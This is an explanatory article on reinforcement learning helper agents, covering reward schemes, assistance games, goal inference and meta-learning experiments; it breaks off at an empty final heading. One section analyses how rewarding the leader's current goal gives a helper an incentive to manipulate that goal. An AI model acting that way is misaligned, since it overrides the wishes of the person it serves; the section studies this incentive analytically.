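# Training reinforcement learning agents to help another agent

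## What it means to train one agent to help another

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that a task's designer assigns to good and bad events. In most research it measures the agent's own success, such as points in a game or distance covered by a walking robot. A smaller body of research rewards the agent for a different agent's success. One agent, the leader, has a goal, and a second agent, the helper, learns to open doors for it, fetch things or keep out of its way. Papers also call the leader the prime, the principal, the main agent or the human, since a simulated leader often represents a person whom a household robot or software assistant might serve.

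### One agent learning by trial and error

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (its position in a maze, say), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed is its policy. A policy can be a simple lookup table or a large neural network, and it can involve chance: left with probability 0.8, right with probability 0.2. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

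G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, shows how experience changes a policy. For every state s and action a the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow. After each action it corrects the estimate:

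new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ × the best Q in the next state)

The learning rate η sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose η is 0.2 and the agent takes the last step to an apple worth 1, which ends the episode. The estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 the next time, and continues towards 1. The cell before it then gains value because it leads to a valuable cell, so the estimates spread backwards through the maze. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it must sometimes try others to find better ones. In *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), the agents acted at random 5% of the time during training. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, or adjust the policy directly by making actions more probable when high returns followed them.

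### Two agents and two doors

The standard mathematical model of a single agent treats everything else, including other agents, as a fixed environment. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), proposed replacing this with the Markov game, a model from game theory. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. The probability of the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent tries to maximise its own return, which depends partly on what the others do. Littman worked out only the case of two agents with exactly opposed interests, using a tiny version of soccer, and acknowledged that this left out cooperation. The same model can also describe helping, where the agents' interests align.

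Suppose a leader is in a corridor with two closed doors. An apple is behind one of them, and the leader can see which. The helper is on the far side of the wall and has a lever for each door, but has time to pull only one per episode. The leader receives a reward of 1 for reaching the apple. In a Markov game, the state would consist of both agents' positions, the apple's position and whether each door is open. The leader's actions are its moves, and the helper's are pulling the left lever, pulling the right lever and waiting. If both doors stay shut, the leader's return is 0 under any policy.

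The closest published experiment is in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021). In a grid with one door, an apple lies behind the door, and only the leader can take it. The door stays open while the helper stands on a switch that the leader cannot operate. If there is a second door, the helper must also work out from the leader's behaviour which door the leader needs open. This problem is called goal inference, and much of the field works on it.

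Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the leader first, froze its policy, and then trained the helper beside it. Because the leader's policy no longer changes, the helper can treat the leader as part of the environment, and single-agent methods apply without modification. Woodward and colleagues trained both agents at once. This lets the leader learn to signal what it wants, but each agent's environment changes as the other learns.

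### Four reward schemes

Now put a coin worth 0.6 on the helper's side of the wall, and let the helper have time for the coin or for one lever. Write h for whatever the environment pays for the helper's own achievements (here, the coin) and ℓ for the leader's reward. The designer chooses what the helper's learning algorithm receives, R. Leaving discounting aside, and supposing that the helper can tell which door is the correct one, the four common choices work out like this:

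| Scheme | Helper's reward | For the coin | For the correct door | What the helper learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | R = h | 0.6 | 0 | Take the coin |
| Shared reward | R = h + ℓ, paid to both agents | 0.6 | 1 | Open the door |
| Weighted sum | R = αh + (1 − α)ℓ | 0.6α | 1 − α | Open the door if α is below 0.625 |
| Other-only reward | R = ℓ | 0 | 1 | Open the door |

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses this form of the weighted sum, taken from the psychology of social value orientation, the weight that a person puts on other people's gains. The agent is completely selfish at α = 1 (own-only reward) and completely selfless at α = 0 (other-only reward). At α = ½, the helper ranks outcomes exactly as it would under shared reward.

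Shared and other-only reward look the same in the table, but they lead to different behaviour if the coin is worth 2. The shared-reward helper then takes the coin and leaves the leader in the corridor, because that gives the pair a higher total, while the other-only helper still pulls the lever. They also differ when the helper cannot tell which door is correct. A guess is worth 0.5 on average, less than the original coin, so a shared-reward helper stops helping and an other-only helper guesses. If there is no coin, h is zero and the two schemes give the same reward. This is the case in many helper experiments. Woodward and colleagues, for instance, correctly describe their set-up both as a joint reward and as maximising another agent's reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies assistance games, in which both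 agents receive the same reward but only the leader knows what it is for.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines each agent's reward as its own reward plus the others' reward multiplied by an altruism level λ. With two agents, this is R = h + λℓ, where h is the agent's own reward and ℓ is the other's. An agent with a λ of 0 is self-interested, and one with a λ of 1 gives both agents equal weight. If both agents have a λ of −1, the game is one of pure opposition, like Littman's. No value of λ removes the agent's own reward, so the scale does not include the helper in the bottom row, which values only the other agent's reward.

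All four schemes give the helper a copy of the reward, so the leader keeps its 1 for the apple. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes a different arrangement, in which players transfer fixed shares of their rewards to one another and the total stays constant. Under that arrangement, a helper could receive the leader's whole reward only if the leader kept none of it.

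Experimenters often penalize the helper for acting. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021), the helper receives the leader's reward minus a penalty whenever it opens a shortcut through a wall. Without the penalty, the helper could open the shortcut every time without learning when the leader needs it.

### Doing the task or making it possible

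The helper with the levers cannot take the apple, and the helper of Keurulainen and colleagues can only open the wall or leave it shut, so all either can do is enable the leader. In the experiment by Woodward and colleagues, the helper can do the entire job. Two agents share a strip of five cells, and objects of two kinds appear in turn at its ends. Collecting a good object adds 1 to the reward and collecting a bad one subtracts 1, whichever agent does it, but only the leader can see which kind is good. After training, the leader acted 3.98 times per episode, compared with 29.48 for a leader trained alone. Even when a good object was right beside it, the leader waited for the helper to cross the strip. Each of the leader's moves reduced the reward by 0.1, so leaving the work to the helper earned a higher reward.

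Whether this is the right sort of help depends on what the leader is supposed to gain from the task. If it only wants the objects, it loses nothing by standing still, but a patient relearning how to set a table loses the exercise if a helper does it. *Smart Help* (2024), a study of simulated household robots, builds this difference into the reward. The helper earns 20 for completing one of the main agent's goals but is penalized 30 if the main agent could have completed that goal alone. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the reward at each step is the sum of one part for the human's action and another for the assistant's, which at least formally separates the two contributions.

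### Measuring help

Franzmeyer and colleagues define a helper's performance as the reward the leader achieves, whatever reward the helper itself learned from. Interpreting that number requires a comparison, and the usual lower baseline is the leader acting alone. In the strip experiment, the leader's reward per episode was 5.99 alone and 9.29 with the helper, out of an expected maximum of about 10. Woodward and colleagues trained a separate leader for the solitary condition, which was the fair choice. A leader taken from a trained pair would have learned to wait for help, so testing it alone would have made the helper look better than it was.

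For an upper comparison, the experimenter tells the helper the leader's goal. With two doors, the leader scores 0 alone, 0.5 on average with a helper that guesses, and 1 with a helper that knows the goal. The guessing helper greatly improves the leader's score without having learned anything about what the leader wants.

Keurulainen and colleagues report results for enough conditions to show the same thing in real data. Their leader walks to one of four goals on a seven-by-seven grid, and each step carries a small penalty, so returns are negative. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the difference in return between no help and informed help that each condition achieves.

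| Condition | Mean return | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wall always closed | −5.85 | 0% |
| Wall always open, penalty included | −5.19 | 48% |
| Helper that has not watched the leader | −4.82 | 75% |
| Helpers that have watched it | −4.66 to −4.59 | 87% to 92% |
| Helper told the goal | −4.48 | 100% |

A helper with no information about the particular leader achieved three quarters of the possible gain. It could see the layout, and when all four goals lay beyond the wall, opening the wall made sense for any leader. Letting the helper watch the leader beforehand added another 12 to 17 percentage points. Comparing only the unaided leader with the best helper would have made the whole improvement look like the result of goal inference.

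Comparing a helper with one that is told the goal isolates the value of knowing the goal only if the informed helper receives no other extra information. The "Oracle Helper" in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) also receives perfect labels for the objects in view and the progress of the task, so its lead over the other helpers reflects better perception as well as better knowledge of the goal. For assistance games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a stricter benchmark. Their "assistance regret" is the gap between the pair's reward and the reward that the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved, so it also includes losses from the leader's mistakes.

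Many studies measure time or effort instead of return. *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) subtracts the number of steps in an assisted run from the number the person needs alone. *NOPA* (2023) divides the episode's length without help by its length with help and subtracts 1, so a helper that halves the time scores 1. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* divides the gain in the rate of objects delivered by the larger of the two rates, with and without the helper, so a helper that doubles the rate scores only 0.5. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking each formula.

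### Generated levels and held-out tests

If the apple is always behind the right-hand door, the helper will learn to pull the right-hand lever and will score a perfect 1. If the apple is then moved, the helper will score 0, because its policy doesn't depend on the leader.

The common remedy is procedural generation, in which a randomised program builds each training level from a few variables, so that the agent rarely meets the same level twice. According to earlier research summarised in *DiscoGen* (2026), agents trained on a distribution of levels tend to learn something that works across it, while agents trained on a few fixed levels may fit only those. In the two-door example, the program would vary the position of the apple, the leader's starting point and perhaps which lever opens which door. Keurulainen and colleagues generate a new grid for every episode, moving the goals, the wall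 and the leader. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses procedural generation on a much larger scale, in simulated kitchens. The generator moves the onions, the pots and the delivery counter and changes the orientation of the layout, and each agent trains for three billion steps.

A held-out test then measures the helper on levels not used in training. Good results on new levels from the same generator show that the helper has not just memorised individual levels. They don't show how it would cope with changes to features the generator keeps constant, and every generator has some. In the grids of Keurulainen and colleagues, for example, the wall moves but is always the same L shape. Similarly, a corridor with three doors would test the lever-puller harder than more corridors with two.

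### Behaviour and motive

Franzmeyer and colleagues define altruistic behaviour as behaviour *intended* to benefit others, sometimes to the actor's disadvantage. But they measure the leader's reward or, in one game, how often pursuers catch the leader, and neither measure captures intention. Most experiments on helpers likewise show that the leader did better, but not what the helper's policy is aimed at.

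Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that the same action can come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate, so an agent's motive is hard to infer from its behaviour. They prove that when an observer watches agents in only one group, several reward functions generally explain the behaviour equally well, even if the observer knows how altruistic each agent is. Watching the same agents with different companions can, under certain conditions, rule out the incorrect reward functions.

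A trained network's "motive" can mean whatever its policy keeps pursuing when circumstances change, without implying anything like a feeling. Three helpers could all open the correct door in every training episode for different reasons. The first has learned to get the leader to its apple, the second to get a coin that drops whenever the leader eats, and the third to pull the lever nearest the leader. The leader's return is 1 with each of them. But the second helper would have no reason to pull a lever once the coins ran out, and the third helper's rule wouldn't determine which lever to pull if the leader waited in the middle of the corridor.

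## Theory: what follows from rewarding the leader's success

Theorists assume a helper that maximises the leader's reward, then derive how it would behave. If the helper does not know what the leader wants, it has reasons to watch, wait and ask, even though nobody rewards it directly for doing so.

### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a helper that sees the world and the leader's actions but not the leader's goal. The leader picks a goal from a finite list at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The two agents take turns, and all rewards are defined from the leader's point of view. The leader's policy is a fixed part of the environment and need not be good.

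Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the leader a second decision-maker. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, is a Markov game with world states S and with actions A_L for the leader and A_H for the helper. Three parts are specific to it:

- a set Θ of possible goals θ;
- a reward R(s, a_L, a_H; θ), which both agents receive;
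- a prior P₀(s, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and goal, which both agents know.

The starting state and the goal θ are random, and only the leader sees θ. At every step both agents see the state, act, and see what the other did. The helper's policy can depend on everything it has seen, but not on θ. In the corridor with two doors, θ is "left" or "right", each with prior probability one half.

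In an assistance game, the helper's objective is always the leader's reward, and it uses what it observes to learn what that reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. If the robot copied the person's reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it learns that the person values coffee and helps them get it.

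### From two agents to one belief

The helper's knowledge of the goal takes the form of a belief, a probability b(θ) for each possible goal. When the leader takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new b(θ) = b(θ) × π(a | s, θ) / Z

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a leader with goal θ would take action a in state s, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the leader steps towards its own door with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. One step to the left raises the helper's belief in the left door from 0.5 to 0.8. A second step to the left would raise it to 0.94, while a step to the right instead would return it to 0.5.

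Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this belief is all the helper needs to remember. Their proof introduces a coordinator that sees only what both agents can see, so it doesn't know the goal. Before each step, the coordinator gives the helper an action and the leader a rule for choosing an action based on its goal, such as "go left if you want the left door, otherwise go right". This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single agent cannot see the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are only |S| × |Θ| possible hidden states. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, so the original game has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the world's state and the helper's belief.

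The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator must choose among |A_L|^|Θ| rules for the leader and |A_H| actions for the helper. With three actions each, there are 27 combinations for two goals and 177,147 for ten. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the exponential factor. The leader knows its goal, so once the planner has a candidate plan for the helper, it can calculate the leader's best reply directly and ignore all other rules. In the test game, two agents prepare a meal and only the leader knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, exact planning took 395 seconds with the old method and 0.11 seconds with the new one. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory.

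Shortcuts of this kind don't make every case easy. Fern and colleagues prove that determining whether a helper can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for such problems. But the proof relies on leaders whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological.

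### When waiting pays

Suppose opening the correct door now gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong one gives −1, and each step the helper spends watching reduces its reward by 0.1. The two doors are equally likely to be correct, and the leader steps towards the correct one with probability 0.8, independently each time. A helper that acts at once has an expected reward of 0. If it watches one step and then opens the door the leader stepped towards, its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

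A second look doesn't improve the helper's chance of being right, which stays at 80%. If the two steps agree, the helper opens the door it would have opened after one look. If they disagree, it is back to guessing. The second look also lowers its expected reward by 0.1, to 0.4, so if there is time for at most two looks, the helper should watch once.

In a longer corridor it can do better by letting the evidence decide when to stop.

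| Rule | Chance of the correct door | Expected cost of waiting | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Watch once | 80% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Watch twice | 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Watch three times and follow the majority | 90% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Watch until one door is two steps ahead | 94% | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The last rule is the best possible one when there is no deadline. It stops after two steps if they agree and continues if they don't, so it spends extra time only on ambiguous episodes.

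The helper watches because doing so raises the leader's expected reward, and it stops when further watching would lower it. The reward has no separate term for patience or curiosity. If each look reduced the reward by more than 0.6, the helper should guess immediately. By the same reasoning, if the helper could ask which door the leader wanted and get a truthful answer for a penalty of 0.2, asking would yield an expected reward of 0.8, more than any amount of watching. Asking would remain the better choice up to a penalty of about 0.41.

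A helper gains nothing by waiting if its mistakes do no harm. Fern and colleagues built a game like this on a grid of 49 cells. The person must open a door to enter each new cell, and the helper can open one door in advance. Opening the wrong door doesn't set the person back, so the helper might as well always try one. Twelve graduate students played the game with helpers that updated their beliefs about the student's goal but did not plan ahead. These helpers saved 51% to 55% of the students' actions, compared with 25% for opening doors at random and 78% for a helper that knew the goal. In simulations, planning several steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62% but took more than 80 times as long per action.

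### Why the leader teaches

The leader in the corridor benefits from being understood because it receives the same reward as the helper. If it can walk straight towards its door every time, one look is worth 0.9. Here the most direct action is also the clearest, but elsewhere a leader may have reason to give up some immediate reward to be clear.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a leader and a helper that make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the leader knows θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The leader first makes two items in any combination. The helper then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If the leader made two staples, as it would working alone, the helper would infer that it prefers staples, but not how weakly, and would make 90 of them, for a total reward of 46.9. If the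 leader makes one of each instead, its own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the helper makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The leader should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

A leader can also signal its goal by waiting. In one of the cooking games of Malik and colleagues, the leader wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If it wants soup, it starts with the tomatoes, which aren't in the sandwich, and if it wants a sandwich, it waits, because both sandwich ingredients also go into the soup and so wouldn't reveal its goal. The helper infers from the pause that the leader wants a sandwich, since a leader that wanted soup would have started with the tomatoes. With this strategy, the pair always prepared the correct meal. When the leader cooked as if alone and the helper interpreted its actions accordingly, they failed up to half the time.

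These are properties of the best pair of policies, but a designer controls only the helper's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both agents is infeasible when the leader is a person. A helper that expects its leader to signal in a code the leader doesn't use can misread the leader's ordinary behaviour.

### Leaders who are still learning, or mistaken

In the standard game, the leader knows its own goal. In Chan's *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), neither agent knows the reward function at the start, and only the human sees the rewards. In his main example, a person drinks either tea or coffee every day. One drink gives her a reward of 1 and the other 0, and she loses 0.1 if she prepares the drink herself.

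If she knew which drink she liked, the robot should watch for one day and then make the same drink every morning. If she doesn't know, that policy serves her first random choice forever, for an average reward of 0.5 a day. She would do better without help, because she would soon discover her preference and earn 0.9 a day. The robot can't learn her preference from her until she knows it, so the best policy first helps her find out. It makes her a drink to try on the first day, lets her choose on the second, and serves that choice from then on, for a reward of 1 a day.

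The belief reduction also becomes harder because the helper now needs beliefs about the human's beliefs. Chan recovers a POMDP by limiting the human to a fixed set of memory states Φ. The number of hidden states then becomes |S| × |Θ| × |Φ|.

A leader can also know its goal but be wrong about how the world works. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues call this the helper-AI problem in *Multi-View Decision Processes*. The human and the AI have the same reward function but different beliefs about what actions lead to, and the AI's beliefs are correct. The AI commits to a policy, and the human responds with whatever would be best if the human's beliefs were correct. In their driving example, a person overestimates the risk of accidents in the fast lanes and can override the car, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

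The best driving policy doesn't help if the person keeps overriding it, so the AI may do better with a slightly worse policy that the person will accept. In simulations, an AI that took the human's errors into account did considerably better than one that assumed the human shared its correct model. When overriding carried only a small penalty, the second AI did worse than one that drove the way the human wanted, because the human corrected it continually and incurred the penalty each time.

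Dimitrakakis and colleagues also prove that the loss from ignoring the disagreement is at most 2γd/(1 − γ)², where d is the largest difference between the two models' predictions and the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. This limit is loose. At the discount factor of 0.95 that they use in their experiments, it equals 760d, while the highest possible return is 20, so the limit is informative only when d is below about 0.026.

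### Learning to assist efficiently

Learning an optimal pair of policies through repeated play is a different problem from planning one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game of T rounds. In each round the leader sees its current goal and acts, the helper sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward. The helper learns how well its response worked but not how well the alternatives would have done.

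The pair must agree on a code that specifies which action the leader takes for each goal and how the helper responds to each action. With ten goals and ten actions per agent, there are 10²⁰ possible codes. The leader's algorithm calculates a good code from the goals seen so far and rarely changes it. The helper runs a separate learning process for each of the leader's actions and adapts when the code changes. The total loss is at most the loss from choosing imperfect codes plus the loss while the helper adapts to each change.

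They measure success by assistance regret, with the benchmark multiplied by a factor α:

α × (reward of the best fixed code in hindsight) − (reward achieved)

The algorithms provably keep this regret to about T^(3/4) for α = 1 − 1/e, or roughly 0.63. The average reward per round therefore approaches at least 63% of the best code's. Halving the remaining gap can take 16 times as many rounds. If the agents agree beforehand on a way for the leader to spell out a new code, the regret falls to about √T, and halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

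The figure is 63% because a new helper response adds less when the existing ones already serve most goals well, and efficient algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns often reach this fraction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more here unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems thought to be hard. Few computer scientists expect this to be true. The limit applies to the worst case, so many actual games may allow much better performance. The 63% guarantee holds only if the leader follows its prescribed algorithm, which a person would not do.

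*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that is easy to solve exactly. In its example, two agents have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. Target A needs both new blocks at the side, while Target B needs one at the side and one on top. The leader moves first and places a block at the side.

A helper that treats the leader as working alone reasons that this was the only sensible move for A and one of two equally good moves for B. If it previously assigned probability b to the leader wanting A, it now assigns 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, the new probability is only one third, so the helper completes B. It would also have completed B if the leader had placed a block on top. A leader that wants A therefore has no move that gets it A, however rational the helper believes the leader to be.

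Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's helper reasons two levels further, considering how a leader that anticipated the simpler helper's response would act. If such a leader wanted B, it would put its block at the top, because no leader that wanted A would put one there. A block at the side must therefore mean A. The calculation has to assume a small chance that the simpler helper deviates from its best move. Otherwise both of the leader's moves would lead to B, and a leader that wanted A would have no reason to prefer either.

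This single round of reasoning provably produces an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the leader's reward. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions of each agent. The result doesn't cover the paperclip game, because signalling there reduces the leader's reward.

### If the prior excludes the true goal

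Suppose the corridor has a third door, further along to the left, and the helper's prior gives it a probability of zero. The leader wants that door and mostly walks left. The helper waits until the left door is two steps ahead, becomes 94% confident that the leader wants it, and opens the wrong door. Watching longer would only make the helper more confident in its mistake, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a new factor, so the third door's probability stays at zero.

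Fern and colleagues prove a limit on the number of mistakes a helper makes in games where wrong help is harmless and the leader always accepts useful help. Their helper offers whichever action suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probability. Each mistake rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so if the true goal has prior probability p, the helper makes at most log₂(1/p) mistakes. This limit grows without bound as p approaches zero, and there is no guarantee when p is zero.

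One remedy, by the same formula, is to give every goal on the list some probability. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the helper makes at most ten mistakes, whatever the leader's real habits are, so broad uncertainty does little harm if each mistake does little harm. Someone still has to write the list, though, and Fern and colleagues say it is unclear how a helper could learn the possible goals by observation. They expect that designers can often write lists that are incomplete but useful.

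Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention that a helper could also stand back when the leader does something very unlikely under every goal the helper considers, such as placing a block far from all the others. This would not work in the corridor, because a leader heading for the third door looks just like one heading for the left door.

### If the leader is irrational in an unexpected way

A leader's irrationality does no harm if the helper models it correctly. Suppose a leader usually steps away from its door before going through, so that only 20% of its steps point the right way. A helper that knew this would read every step in reverse and do as well as before. A helper that assumed 80% would earn −0.7 by watching once and −1.18 by waiting for a two-step lead, compared with 0 for guessing immediately. Waiting for a two-step lead was the best rule under the correct model, but it is the worst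 of the three here because the helper collects more evidence and misreads all of it.

One reply is that the helper should expect some noise in the leader's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the helper assumed the leader to be, and the helper did best with an intermediate value. A helper learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, but if it expects perfection, a leader trying to teach it has too few ways to show the difference between similar goals.

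Teaching also makes the pair more robust to the leader's errors. In a cooking game with four recipes, Malik and colleagues found that pairs with a leader that taught prepared the correct meal more than 90% of the time, even when the leader made random errors. When the leader cooked as if alone, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational leader and 40% with one that made errors. But these errors were random and were rarer when they would lose more reward, unlike a consistent habit of stepping the wrong way.

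Chan tested helpers with simulated humans they were not trained for. The human played four slot machines with unknown odds for 15 rounds, and the helper could choose a machine itself or leave the choice to the human. One type of human stayed with a machine after a win and switched after a loss. It averaged 8.48 wins alone, 9.94 with a helper trained for it, and at least 9.45 with helpers trained for other types. Another type usually chose the machine with the best record so far. It averaged 9.19 wins alone and 9.42 with its own helper, but only 8.99 with a helper trained for a human that explored differently. A mismatched helper can therefore be much better than none or slightly worse, depending on how well the human plays alone. Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-view Sequential Games*, likewise report that an AI can be useful without accurate beliefs about the human's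 model.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend helpers that look for signals even in leaders that may not be sending any, arguing that such helpers respond more to what the leader does and so give it more control. In the block game this is true for a leader that knows the code, but other leaders can end up worse off. Suppose the leader wants A 20% of the time and, when it wants B, chooses between the side and the top at random. The simpler helper always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The helper that looks for signals takes every side block to mean A and is right only 60% of the time. It does better only if the leader learns that the top means B.

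### If the helper can change the leader's goal

All these models assume that the helper cannot affect what the leader wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Chan make θ constant, and Fern and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the goal change between rounds but fix the whole sequence in advance. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist if the goals can depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

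Without this assumption, rewarding the leader's success can reward manipulation. Suppose the helper in the corridor can, for a penalty of 0.1, make the leader want whatever is behind the left door. It then opens the left door, which satisfies the leader every time, and gets a reward of 0.9, compared with 0.59 for watching patiently and 0.8 for asking. But the same behaviour is worth −0.1 when measured by the leader's original goal, because half the leaders wanted the other door.

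The helper's incentive to manipulate the leader therefore depends on which goal the reward refers to. Training the helper on the reward the leader actually receives uses the leader's current goal, so the helper can get more reward by manipulating that goal. Using the leader's original goal removes the incentive, but a leader that changes its mind for good reasons halfway down the corridor would then still get the door it no longer wants.

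Prohibiting all influence on the leader would rule out much useful help. Chan's robot serves someone a drink so that she can discover whether she likes it, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues' car drives in a way that discourages its passenger from taking over. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight* describes later work in which an AI steers a person by making some actions take more effort or by changing how much influence the person's actions seem to have. It calls such steering an adversarial attack on the human, in machine-learning terms.

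In Chan's example the person's taste is fixed, so we can still tell help from manipulation. The robot's influence helps her if her later drinks suit that taste better. When a person's taste can change, an assistance game has no rule for choosing between the old goal and the new one, so the designer has to supply one.

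## Simulation experiments: helpers that must work out the leader's goal

Theoretical models give the helper a list of possible goals, a prior and a formula for updating its belief, but a neural network in a reinforcement learning experiment usually gets none of these. In two studies from 2019, Woodward and colleagues showed that a network can still learn to infer a leader's goal from the leader's movements. Earlier agents already adapted within an episode to the rewards they received. The two studies were new in hiding the rewards from the helper, so that it had to adapt to the leader's behaviour instead.

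### Learning to learn the goal

Each training episode has a new task. In the foraging game on the five-cell strip, the tasks differ in which kind of object is good. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a task and clears both agents' memories.
2. It shows the leader which kind of object is good. The helper sees the same objects without that information.
3. Both agents act until the episode ends. The program records the rewards without showing them to the helper, and the weights of both networks stay fixed.
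4. After a batch of 100 episodes, the program uses the recorded joint reward to adjust both networks.

The memory is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next:

hₜ = LSTM(oₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common type of recurrent network. A final layer turns the hidden state hₜ into an estimate of the return for each action. The hidden state depends on everything the agent has observed since the episode began, so the leader's action at step 5 can change the helper's action at step 50, even though the network's weights stay the same.

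The good kind changes from episode to episode, so the weights can't store which kind to collect. A helper that always collected the same kind would gain 1 as often as it lost 1. To do better, it must base its choice on what the leader does. Training therefore adjusts the weights so that the network infers the good kind from the leader's actions, and the hidden state holds what the helper has inferred so far in the current episode. The hidden state plays roughly the same role as the belief b(θ) in an assistance game, though nobody programs the network to calculate probabilities. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

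Because the trained helper needs no reward to adapt to a new task, a person can take the leader's place without writing a reward function or preparing demonstrations.

### A code made of moving and standing still

In the foraging game, 20 objects appear during an episode of 100 steps, and each stays for nine steps. Having a helper raised the reward from 5.99 to 9.29. About three quarters of this gain came from the leader making 25.5 fewer moves, which saved 2.55 at a penalty of 0.1 per move. The rest came from better collecting.

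The trained pairs used a simple code. The leader collected the first object if it was good and stood still if it was bad, which led the helper to infer that the other kind was good. Either way, the helper collected the good objects that followed. The code was slightly wasteful, because a single step towards a good object would have been enough of a signal.

Woodward and colleagues saw this division of labour develop in three phases. The leader first learned to collect good objects itself, then the two agents learned to communicate and collect together, and finally the leader left the collecting to the helper. This order makes sense because the helper can't learn from the leader's movements which kind is good until those movements depend on it.

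### A larger grid

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, moved the game to a five-by-five grid with ten objects and only ten steps per episode. They trained ten leader-helper pairs and tested each on 100 tasks that had not appeared in training. In one version the leader moved without penalty, and in another each of its moves reduced the joint reward by 0.4. The figures in brackets give the part of the reward that came from the helper's own actions.

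| Condition | Leader moves for free | Each leader move costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Helper without memory | 4.1 (0.0) | 2.0 (1.3) |
| Helper with memory | 4.6 (1.3) | 3.6 (3.2) |
| Helper told the goal | 4.9 (2.4) | 4.0 (4.0) |

The helper with memory achieved about two thirds of the possible gain when the leader could move without penalty and 86% when the penalty for moving was high. In a ten-step episode, each step spent working out the leader's goal is a large share of the time. A leader that can move without penalty collects objects itself during those steps, so a helper that starts late has less to add.

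These scores are better evidence of goal inference than the leader's success usually is. A helper that ignored the leader would collect good and bad objects equally often, so it would contribute nothing on average. A contribution of 1.3, or 3.2 with the penalty, must therefore come from information about the goal.

Comparison with a helper without memory, whose network received only the current step, shows what the recurrent network adds. With free movement, the helper without memory moved 80% of the time but never collected an object, and the pair did no better than the leader alone. With the movement penalty, it contributed 1.3, though the result varied widely between training runs. It could possibly contribute because the current scene can preserve some information. For example, a leader that takes one step towards a good object and stops is still pointing at it several steps later.

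### Following the leader and asking it

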